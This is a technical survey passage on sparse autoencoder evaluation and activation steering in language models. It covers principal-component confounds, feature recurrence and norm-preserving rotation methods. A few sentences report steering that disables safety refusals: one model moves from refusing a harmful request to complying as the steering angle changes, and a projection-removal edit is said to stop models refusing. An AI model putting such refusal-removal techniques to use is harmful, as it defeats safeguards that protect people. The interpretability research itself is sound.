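Each FVU on the right compares the error in one part with the variance in that part. Training minimises squared error, so an SAE learns to rebuild PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3 per cent of the total error lay along PC1. Dropping the first term leaves

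FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is about 0.97 and the reported error is 0.4 per cent, so the error outside PC1 is about 0.004/0.03, or 13 per cent. The unrounded figures, 96.85 and 0.44 per cent, give 14.1 per cent, which matches the direct measurement. Rounding matters more as w approaches 1, because the error is multiplied by 1/(1 − w). In Qwen-2.5-7B this factor is about 890, but rounding w to 99.9 per cent would make it 1,000.

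| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Qwen's SAE has the lowest reported error in the table but the highest error outside PC1. Each state's projection on PC1 alone would explain 99.89 per cent of Qwen's variance, and the SAE explains 99.96 per cent.

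The error outside PC1 is a better guide than the reported error, but it doesn't measure harm to the model. Replacing Qwen's states with the SAE's reconstructions raised the next-word loss by 0.12. The rise was 0.24 in Pythia-6.9B, where 28 per cent is unexplained outside PC1. Massive activations still affect the error outside PC1. Delisle and Tan's measurements imply that about a quarter of this error in Qwen came from the 1.9 per cent of tokens with the largest norms.

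The reported error also depends on the length of the texts, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer ones. Delisle and Tan tested this with a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M. When they increased text length from 128 to 2,049 tokens, PC1's share of the variance fell from 88 to 33 per cent and the reported error rose from 2.4 to 11.9 per cent. Outside PC1, the error fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8 per cent.

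### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose a token's state, after subtracting the mean, has length 1,000 and points along the unit vector v of PC1. A single feature with direction v and coefficient 1,000 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features that each make an angle of 60° with v:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.866u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.866u

Here u is any unit vector at right angles to v. If both coefficients are 1,000, the parts along u cancel and the sum is 1,000v. TopK limits only the number of active features, so both solutions have zero loss as long as they fit within the limit. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such solutions exist. Another training run can produce a different u, and if the two u vectors are at right angles, features from the two runs have a cosine of only 0.25.

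Removing d₁ while keeping d₂ changes the reconstruction to 500v − 866u, which points 60° away from the original state. The error has length 1,000, the same as if both features were missing. If the features made angles of 80° with v, removing one would leave an error of about 2,900. The next block reads only the direction of the state, so losing the cancellation between the features' u components can do much more harm than losing some length along PC1.

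### Important features that do not recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features had a close counterpart in the other run. Delisle and Tan use a looser criterion. They count a feature as recurring if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other run.

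Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much next-word loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the models with the most dominant PC1, the most important features recurred less reliably across runs than average, the opposite of what one would expect. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Removing one feature could raise GPT-2's perplexity by 17 per cent.

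The features responsible are partly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan measure alignment as the squared cosine between a feature's direction and PC1. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the usual rate. Between 38 and 106 features per model, about 1 per cent of those in use, had intermediate alignments. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles, and at most 2.6 per cent of them recurred. A few dictionaries also had one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recurred in every run.

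Removing only part of each feature's contribution tests whether lost cancellation causes the damage. Removing GPT-2's top 50 features one at a time raised the loss by amounts that sum to 4.83. Removing only the parts outside PC1 gave a sum of 4.71, and removing only the parts along PC1 gave 0.06. In Qwen, when a group of 141 PC1-aligned features was removed all at once, most of the damage came from the parts along PC1. This is expected from the two-feature example, because the parts outside PC1 cancel when the features are removed together. The same test in GPT-2 gave a more mixed result.

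The results also depend on how an experimenter removes a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with another typical of that feature, 83 per cent of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred. Massive activations vary little between texts, so this replacement may leave the cancellation nearly intact. But in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5 per cent recurred under the same test, so setting features to zero isn't the only cause of the instability.

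### What an L1 penalty changes

In the worked example, the single aligned feature has a coefficient of 1,000, while the two features at 60° have coefficients that sum to 2,000. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of the coefficients, so it should favour the aligned feature.

Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2. As they raised its strength from 0 to 0.3, the share of recurring features among the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The number of active features and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1 per cent.

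This only partly supports their explanation. The number of features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to about 1,300, although it should have fallen under the simple argument, and such features still filled 73 per cent of the top 50. They became much more reproducible, with 72 per cent recurring. The penalty seems to make different runs divide up PC1 in similar ways, without assigning it to one feature. The penalty's strength also needs to be chosen carefully, since in another GPT-2 experiment with the same penalty but clipped gradients, the SAEs collapsed to about 53 working features.

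Older SAEs that use ReLU with an L1 penalty show no such instability. In all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested, 95 to 100 per cent of these SAEs' top 50 features recurred. But they reconstruct less accurately. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 explained 83 per cent of the variance with about 62 active features, while a TopK SAE explained 89 per cent with 64.

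### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | New SAE needed | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove PC1 before training | Yes | Important features recur, and reconstruction improves | One extra number per token |
| Leave PC1-aligned features out of the ranking | No | Important features recur | Reconstruction is no better |
| Filter out extreme norms | Yes | Variance explained becomes informative | The SAE fails on the excluded tokens |
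| Whiten the states | Yes | Single features predict labels better | Higher total error |

To remove PC1 before training, which Delisle and Tan call bypass:

1. Estimate the mean state and the unit vector v of PC1 from a sample. They used 50,000 states for PC1.
2. Subtract the mean from each state, remove its projection on v, and train the SAE on what is left.
3. Add the projection and the mean back before inserting a reconstruction into the model.

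The third step is essential. When Delisle and Tan replaced the projection on PC1 with its average in the running Qwen model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44.

The table gives the percentage of features that recurred in another run. The last two columns also refer to the 50 most important features.

| Model | All features | 50 most important | PC1-aligned features left out | PC1 removed before training |
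|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Bypass also reduced the error outside PC1, by 34 per cent in Qwen but by less than 5 per cent in the other models. The standard SAEs had used much of their capacity to represent PC1. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features had an alignment with PC1 of at least 0.01. At ordinary tokens, 27 of the 64 reached that level in Qwen, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, which probably explains why Qwen improved so much. The projection adds one number per token, but this accounts for little of the improvement. When the SAEs used 63 features to offset the extra number, Qwen kept 99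 per cent of its gain, and three other models kept 68 to 80 per cent.

Someone with an existing SAE can instead compute each feature's alignment with PC1 and drop features at 0.01 or above from the ranking. This excluded between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent of the features in use. The fixed cutoff is less suitable for narrow models, because about 2.4 per cent of random directions exceed it at a width of 512 and almost none do at 4,096. Another option that takes little compute is to calculate importance using only the loss at positions after the first. In GPT-2, this raised the recurrence rate among the top 50 features from 5.5 to 70 per cent.

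An SAE trained without the long states fails on them, so its user has to keep the original states instead of substituting the SAE's reconstructions. Dropping only the first position is a weaker filter. It works in Llama-3.1-8B when the text begins with the start marker, but without the marker, PC1 still held 91 per cent of the variance after that position was dropped. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 still held 92 per cent.

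Whitening rotates the states onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so all components have equal variance. The inverse operation restores the original scale after reconstruction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. With whitening, accuracy using the single best feature rose from about 0.76 to 0.81, while the share of variance explained fell by about 5 per cent. Scores on two tests of whether removing features affects only the intended concept improved greatly for ReLU SAEs but did not change significantly for TopK SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt note that whitening gives equal importance to directions that may contain only noise.

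Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside PC1 in Qwen by 39 per cent, and bypass with the same total number of coefficients reduced it by 38 per cent. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE.

The similarity is less surprising than it looks because, in this model, the procedure is closer to a partial bypass than to full whitening. To limit noise, it adds a constant to each component's variance before dividing, equal to 0.01 per cent of PC1's variance. All the other components of Qwen's states together hold only about 0.11 per cent of the variance, so the constant is far larger than the variance of almost every one of them. The procedure therefore mostly shrinks PC1, reducing its share of the total variance to around a tenth, and leaves the other components in roughly their original proportions.

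### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also compared the two kinds of error in SAEs published by other groups. The median ratio of error outside PC1 to total error was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. But the ratio varied between layers. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, it was 1.56, so a reported error of 25 per cent corresponded to an error of 39 per cent outside PC1.

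Preprocessing explains some of the low ratios. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each token, and the ratio for one of them is 1.03 when the error is measured on the normalised states and 10.9 when it is measured on the original ones. Both figures are correct, but SAEs should be compared using errors on the same scale.

*Qwen-Scope* gives no cutoff for the norm filter used in its training, so Delisle and Tan evaluated its SAEs both with and without a filter of their own. At layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, the ratio was between 92 and 220 on all tokens, and about 1.03 after they removed the 0.8 per cent of states with extreme norms. For one SAE at layer 18, filtering raised the reported error from 23 to 33 per cent because it removed a large part of the variance that was easy to reconstruct. Without the filter, the SAE's error outside PC1 was 21 times the variance there, despite the lower reported error.

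### The agreement-flipping test

To test whether a better ranking yields more useful features, Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". They took two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied the values of five features from one to the other. They had picked these five from the 50 most important features, using separate examples. An edit succeeded if it flipped the preferred verb and copying the same features from a sentence with a different non-subject noun did not.

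| Model | Standard ranking | PC1-aligned features left out | PC1 removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In the first three models, tiles had pushed the useful features out of the top 50. Retraining did not clearly improve on filtering the ranking, so the original dictionaries already contained suitable features. A single feature worked almost as well as five, with success rates of 31.8 and 31.9 per cent respectively in Pythia-1.4B. The result matters most to people who first shortlist features by their effect on general text. Those who search the whole dictionary for features that affect agreement may never encounter the problem.

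The benefit was also far from universal. In Pythia-160M, every ranking scored zero. In a harder test, where the edit had to change which person's name came next in a sentence, GPT-2's score rose from 0.4 to 12 per cent, but the other models gained at most about 2 percentage points.

### Where PC1 makes little difference

Gemma's most important features recurred in 87 to 92 per cent of cases without bypass, which added only a few percentage points. PC1 is weaker in these models, and tiles account for less of the total importance. The problem can also disappear with depth. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11 per cent of the variance, 96 per cent of the top features recurred without correction.

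Delisle and Tan tested sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few SAE features, by using the best 20 features to classify sentiment, news topics and emotions. Accuracy averaged over four datasets differed by less than one percentage point between the standard and bypass SAEs in all eight models. Removing PC1 from the full states also left a linear probe's accuracy almost unchanged. Probing selects features that predict the label, so it is unlikely to select tiles.

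Bypass didn't make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible either. The share of all features that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

The confound also appears in DINOv2, a vision model. PC1 held 96 per cent of the variance, and an SAE with a reported error of 1.3 per cent left 34 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Adding register tokens, which take over the role of image patches with extreme norms, reduced PC1's share to 4 per cent and nearly closed the gap between the reported error and the error outside PC1.

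### Dense features and recurring subspaces

Deleting every feature that fires often would be a mistake. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They removed the subspace that these features span from the model's states and trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned hardly any dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the states, not just a quirk of training.

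Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of one line. Some pairs track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track the main topic or the uncertainty of the next prediction. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component (PC1) and has no obvious meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparser ones.

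This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's result. PC1 is a real and important direction, even if how one SAE divides it into features is arbitrary. Firing rate is also a poor way to find tiles, because those in Llama-3.1-8B fire almost exclusively at the start of the text. Alignment with PC1 identifies tiles directly and excludes dense features that represent something else.

Gerasimov and colleagues' conclusion about importance seems to contradict Delisle and Tan's. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in seed. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. Masking random sets of the unstable features did little harm, even when these sets were four times as large as the sets of stable features used for comparison.

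PC1 probably accounted for much less of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data than in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, perhaps because the texts were longer. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained 89 per cent of the variance, whereas rebuilding PC1 alone would have explained 97 per cent in Delisle and Tan's data. The studies also disagree only about the top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence.

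Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features lie in subspaces that recur across runs. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features fitted the unstable features of other runs almost as well as that run's own. In a simulation, they generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. A plane allows many equally good choices of features, much as a large PC1 component does. For PC1-aligned features in Qwen, though, Delisle and Tan measured a subspace overlap of only 0.36 between runs, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.04.

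More training data improves recurrence, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction came close to the reference's early in training, but under a strict criterion only 2 per cent of features matched the reference's after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Delisle and Tan's absolute recurrence rates might therefore be higher with more data. Their comparisons between rankings are less exposed to this problem, since all the SAEs had the same training budget.

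### Checks for a reader of an SAE paper

1. Look for PC1's share of the variance, w, at the same layer and on the same tokens. Divide the reported FVU by 1 − w. If the paper gives only the variance explained, compare it with w, which is what PC1 alone would achieve.
2. Check the text length, the start marker and any norm filter. After filtering, the authors should compute the mean and the variance again on the remaining tokens.
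3. Find out whether the error refers to raw, normalised or whitened states. For a comparison between SAEs, ask for the error on one common scale and for the rise in next-word loss when reconstructions replace the states.
4. If the paper ranks features by importance, look for their alignment with PC1. The ranking should still support the conclusion without the features above 0.01, and with typical values in place of zeros.
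5. Ask for a second training seed and the matching criterion. A cosine of 0.7 between decoder directions is easier to meet than the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose, which also requires the encoders to match.
6. Don't accept readable feature descriptions as a substitute for recurrence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the features still received high interpretability scores although few of them recurred.

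## Steering: how far to turn and how long to leave the vector

The standard steering recipe, which replaces h with h + αs, has only one setting, the strength α, but it changes both the state's norm and its angle to the concept direction s. A state with norm r and concept score c ends up with

new norm = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new concept score = (rc + α) / new norm

When α = 20, adding αs to a state of norm 100 that is orthogonal to s raises its norm to 102 and its concept score to 0.20. For an orthogonal state of norm 20, the norm rises to 28.3 and the concept score to 0.71. Both projections on s rise by 20, but the next block uses only a state's direction, so it receives a signal 3.6 times as strong from the shorter state.

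### Why a coefficient doesn't carry over

A fixed α turns a typical state less at later layers because norms usually grow with depth. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that norms also grow with model size, so a large model could look harder to steer than a small one merely because both were steered with the same α.

The steering vector also has its own length. It is usually the average state over examples that show a behaviour minus the average over examples that don't. The length of this difference depends on the concept and the layer, so multiplying the raw difference by a coefficient α leaves two lengths uncontrolled. Scaling the difference to length 1 fixes one, and expressing α as a multiple of some reference length fixes the other.

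*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the average norm of the states from its negative examples as the reference. This makes strengths comparable between layers, but states with different norms still turn by different amounts, and sinks can inflate the average. In the earlier example of 127 states of norm 10 and one of norm 1,000, the average is 17.7. A step of half that would turn an ordinary state orthogonal to the steering vector by 42 degrees. Using the median norm, which is 10, avoids this inflation and gives the intended 27 degrees.

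*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests steering steps from 0 to 1 times each token's own norm. A step of 0.2 turns a state orthogonal to the steering vector by about 11 degrees, and a step of 1 turns it by 45 degrees, whatever the state's length.

A whole norm is a very large step, though. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), average norms at layers 22 to 24 were about 244 to 391, while the differences between class averages had lengths of only 33 to 59. A step of one full norm would have been about seven times as long as those differences, and the study warns that it would have produced degenerate text. Calibrating by the norm makes strengths comparable but doesn't show which ones are reasonable, so it helps to record the length of the class difference too.

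### Solving for the angle

It is also possible to choose the concept score γ that a state should end up with, and work out the α that produces it. Aparin and Gaintseva split the state into a part along s and a part at right angles to s, which has unit vector v:

h = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·v)

Adding αs changes only the part along s:

h + αs = (rc + α)·s + r√(1 − c²)·v

For a concept score of γ, the lengths of the two parts must be in the ratio γ to √(1 − γ²). Solving for α gives

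α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

The part along v still has length r√(1 − c²), and this must now equal √(1 − γ²) times the new norm. The norm has therefore changed by a factor of

√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²)

For a state that starts orthogonal to s (c = 0), the formulas give the following values.

| Target γ | Turn | α as a multiple of r | New norm as a multiple of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.01 |
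| 0.3 | 17.5° | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 64.2° | 2.06 | 2.29 |

Up to about γ = 0.3, adding a vector lengthens the state by only 5 per cent, so it hardly matters whether the experimenter then restores the norm. Given the lengths from *FearCaut-Qwen*, reaching γ = 0.3 requires adding a vector about twice as long as the natural difference between the classes, and reaching γ = 0.7 requires one about seven times as long.

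The formula can also turn a state away from s. If a token already has a score of 0.6 and the target is 0.3, α is negative, so someone who only wants to strengthen a concept would skip such tokens. A target of γ = 0 gives α = −rc, which removes the projection on s. Arditi and colleagues used this intervention to stop models from refusing requests.

### What the rotating methods hold fixed

Rescaling h + αs back to norm r turns the addition into a rotation. The next block normalises its input, so restoring the norm cannot change the update that block computes. Rotation methods differ from plain addition in how far they turn each token's state and in how large later updates are relative to that state. They also differ from one another in what else they preserve.

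| Method | How far it turns a state | What it preserves besides the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering | To a set angle within a fixed plane | Everything outside the plane |
| Selective Steering | By a set angle within a fixed plane, at some layers only | Everything outside the plane |
| Spherical Steering | By a fraction of its angle to s | The direction of the part orthogonal to s |
| COAST | To a set concept score | As much as possible of what other features use |

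In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) use a plane whose axes are the concept direction and the main direction in which concept directions vary across layers. They turn the part of a state that lies in this plane to a chosen angle without changing its length. They edit the normalised copies of the state that blocks read, so the residual stream changes only through what the blocks then write. In one example with Qwen2.5-7B, the model refused a harmful request at 20 degrees, answered with a fictional example at 100, complied at 200 and redirected the request to something harmless at 300.

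The length of the state's in-plane part limits this method. If that part is a fifth of the state's norm, the concept score can't exceed 0.2 at any angle. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this limit: Angular Steering preserved Gemma-2-9B's performance on other tasks but changed its refusals less than 10 per cent of the time.

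Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, rotate the in-plane part by a set angle rather than to a set angle, and only at layers where the two classes' average projections have opposite signs. They tested eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters at 10-degree steps around the circle. Perplexity never exceeded their threshold of 2.0 with Selective Steering, but it often did with Angular Steering, especially in the smallest models. Selective Steering also changed refusals more reliably in models that had resisted Angular Steering.

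Dang and Ngo attribute part of the improvement to norm preservation, arguing that Angular Steering's formula distorts the norm. But the formula as printed replaces the in-plane part with one of equal length and leaves the rest unchanged, so by Pythagoras's theorem the norm stays the same. The choice of layers is a more likely cause of the improvement. Their rule for choosing layers also has a weakness, because it depends on where zero lies. Class averages that project to 12 and 8 are as far apart as those that project to 2 and −2, yet the rule would skip the layer with 12 and 8.

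You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, turn the state straight towards s. If θ is the angle between them, the new direction is

u_new = [sin((1 − t)θ)·u + sin(tθ)·s] / sin θ

where t runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way). Most states are nearly orthogonal to any given direction, so t = 0.5 takes them to a concept score of about 0.7. A gate reduces t for tokens that already lean towards s. It computes −tanh(κc) from the concept score c, leaves the token alone if the result is below a threshold, and otherwise turns it further the higher the result is. In their own test of this method, Sadeghi and Becker set κ to 20 and the threshold to −0.15. With those values, a token with a concept score of 0.05 stays as it is, while one with −0.05 turns by 79 per cent of the maximum.

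On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, You and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average multiple-choice score from 38.2 to 53.2, while plain addition raised it to 40.5. They scored written answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. Their method raised this score from 48.2 to 54.6, while addition raised it to 49.7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method raised the written-answer score from 74.4 to 77.8, but addition lowered it to 68.0.

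Preserving the norm did not protect the model from turning too far, as their test of different maximum strengths on Llama-3.1-8B shows.

| Maximum t | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
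| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At full strength, nearly every answer was truthful but few were useful. The multiple-choice score kept rising with strength, so tuning on that score alone would have led to the worst setting for written answers.

The comparison with addition also changes both the gate and how far each token turns. You et al. ran the rotation without its gate and matched the two methods by how much they reduced the number of directions in which states vary. Rotation still scored 8 to 10 points higher on multiple choice. This is evidence for rotation over fixed addition, but it does not separate the effects of norm and angle.

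### Turning without disturbing other features

Many states share a given norm and concept score. In three dimensions, they form a circle around s, like a line of latitude. In 4,096 dimensions, they form a sphere with 4,094 dimensions. Turning the original state straight towards s reaches the nearest of these states, which is the best choice if steps of the same size do equal harm in every direction.

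Nguyen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because models use some directions much more than others. Their method, COAST, searches for the state x with the required norm and concept score that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of ordinary states, so a step is penalized more along directions in which those states are large. If Σ is the same in all directions, the solution is the direct rotation.

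COAST beat plain addition by up to 20 points of task accuracy at the same rate of steering success. Compared with direct rotation, it gained at most 2.1 points of steering success and lost 0.7 points in one of the four models, while average task accuracy differed by no more than 0.4 points. Most of the advantage over addition therefore comes from the rotation. If the sample includes first tokens at their natural length, Σ may protect little except the direction of the massive activations.

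Aparin and Gaintseva's results also suggest that the direct route is hard to improve on. When they moved steered states off this route by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) without changing the norm or the concept score, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.2. Moving the states the opposite way did about as much harm. If the direct route had been clearly wrong along the directions they tried, one of the two moves should have helped.

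### Six methods at matched angles

To test whether the norm itself matters, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each method used the same concept direction and edited every token's state three-quarters of the way through the network.

| Method | Same for every token | Norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | The added vector | Changed |
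| Fixed addition, norm restored | The added vector | Original |
| Matched addition | The final concept score γ | Changed |
| Spherical | The final concept score γ | Original |
| Fixed turn | The angle turned | Original |
| Spherical, norm scaled | The final concept score γ | β times the original |

For the methods without a fixed γ, they adjusted the strength until the average concept score matched the target. They measured the intended effect on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. To measure damage, they used perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

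Matched addition and the spherical method produce states with identical directions, so any difference between them comes from the norm. They performed alike at low γ, but at high γ the spherical method had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy, so keeping the original norm hurt performance. This contradicts the usual argument for rotation, that changing the norm moves the state outside the model's usual range.

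Preserving the norm did not determine stability among the other methods either. Fixed turns and fixed additions with restored norms both keep the norm, but fixed turns raised perplexity far more at high strength. According to the paper, restoring the norm after a fixed addition made little difference, but the pair's blog post, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, says it worsened the text.

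Other studies provide some support for restoring the norm. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores it after each addition and also limits the projection on the steering vector, and reports better text with the same steering applied. The two safeguards were tested together, so the improvement may come from the limit on the projection. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) keeps the projection between 0 and 40, which allows a concept score of up to 0.4 in a state of norm 100 but only 0.1 in a state of norm 400. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that rotation defended models against harmful prompts better than a matched additive update, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

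In their last experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of the norm by holding γ fixed and multiplying the norm by β. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's and the change in task score in percentage points.

| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
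| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, lengthening the state by 20 per cent (β = 1.2) cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. β = 1.2 was the best setting in all 70 comparisons. Task scores varied by at most 2.5 points across values of β. The norm therefore affects fluency much more than it affects the concept.

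Lengthening the state helps less in practice than the factor of 1.8 suggests, because a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is about as unusable as one with 152 times. Turning that far also had no benefit, since the task gain was larger at γ = 0.3, where perplexity rose by only about 70 per cent and the norm made almost no difference. Between γ = 0.3 and 0.5, the task gain at the original norm rose by less than a point, while perplexity more than quadrupled. For concepts like these, the angle matters more than the length, and lengthening the state helps only a little, at turns that are probably too large.

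### Why a longer state does less damage

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state's norm determines how much it can represent. On their account, if the norm is fixed, a strong turn toward a concept uses most of it for that concept and leaves too little for the rest of the context, while a state with a larger norm has room for both.

Taken literally, this can't be right for a pre-norm model. At γ = 0.7, the concept takes up 49 per cent of the squared length at any norm. The next block therefore receives the same normalised vector for β = 1 and β = 1.2, and the context's share is the same in both cases.

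Lengthening a state by 20 per cent reduces the weight of later updates, because it is equivalent to dividing every later update at that position by 1.2. This equivalence follows from the architecture. It may also explain the perplexity results, but Aparin and Gaintseva did not test that inference.

There are at least two reasons why smaller updates might help:

- A strong turn gives later blocks an input unlike anything in training, so their updates may be wrong. Smaller wrong updates do less harm.
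- Turning a state from c = 0 to γ = 0.7 at constant norm shrinks everything orthogonal to s to 71 per cent of its length. Later updates then overwrite the context more than usual. Lengthening the state by a factor of 1.40 would restore the original balance, and matched addition does exactly that.

Testing larger values of β would distinguish the two explanations. Perplexity at γ = 0.7 should keep falling beyond β = 1.40 if the updates are wrong, but start to rise again if the problem is balance. The existing results slightly favour the explanation that the updates are wrong, because at γ = 0.3 balance returns at a β of about 1.05, yet 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in 40 of 70 comparisons.

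Neither explanation accounts for why fixed addition gives similar results with and without the norm restored. Those two methods also differ only in norm, so restoring it should make later updates count for more and make the text worse. The blog post's version of the result would fit this, but the paper's doesn't. The first token may complicate the comparison, because fixed addition barely turns it, while the methods with a target score turn it as far as any other token.

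### Steering a sink

Rules that depend on a token's own norm or angle affect attention sinks very differently than a fixed addition does. Suppose a sink has a norm of 1,000 and is orthogonal to s. Adding 20s turns it by 1.1 degrees, which is about the angle between the two unrelated sink states in the earlier worked example. Steering to a target of γ = 0.5 turns it by 30 degrees, which would require an α of 577 by addition.

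No experiment described here applies a steering vector only to a sink, so the consequences must partly be inferred. In the closest experiment, Mao and colleagues overwrote one coordinate of the first token. When they set it to strongly negative values, the token's share of attention fell by roughly half and its massive activations disappeared.

A 30-degree turn shrinks the spikes in the normalised copy to 87 per cent of their former size, so the copy no longer matches the nearly fixed vector that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, a sink that scored 7 above each of 1,000 other tokens received 52 per cent of the attention. If the sink scored 10 and the other tokens 3, reducing the sink's score in proportion to the spikes, to 8.7, would lower its share to 22 per cent. At γ = 0.7, its share would be 6 per cent. The real change also depends on how the queries respond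 to the added concept, which could raise the sink's score or lower it further.

Steering a sink also changes its value vector. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that steering a token alters both how much attention it receives and what it contributes. A sink normally contributes little, but a steered one would pass a fixed vector to every token that attends to it, even in heads that would otherwise add almost nothing. This may matter a great deal, because *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal steering works largely through attention values and that freezing the attention patterns makes little difference.

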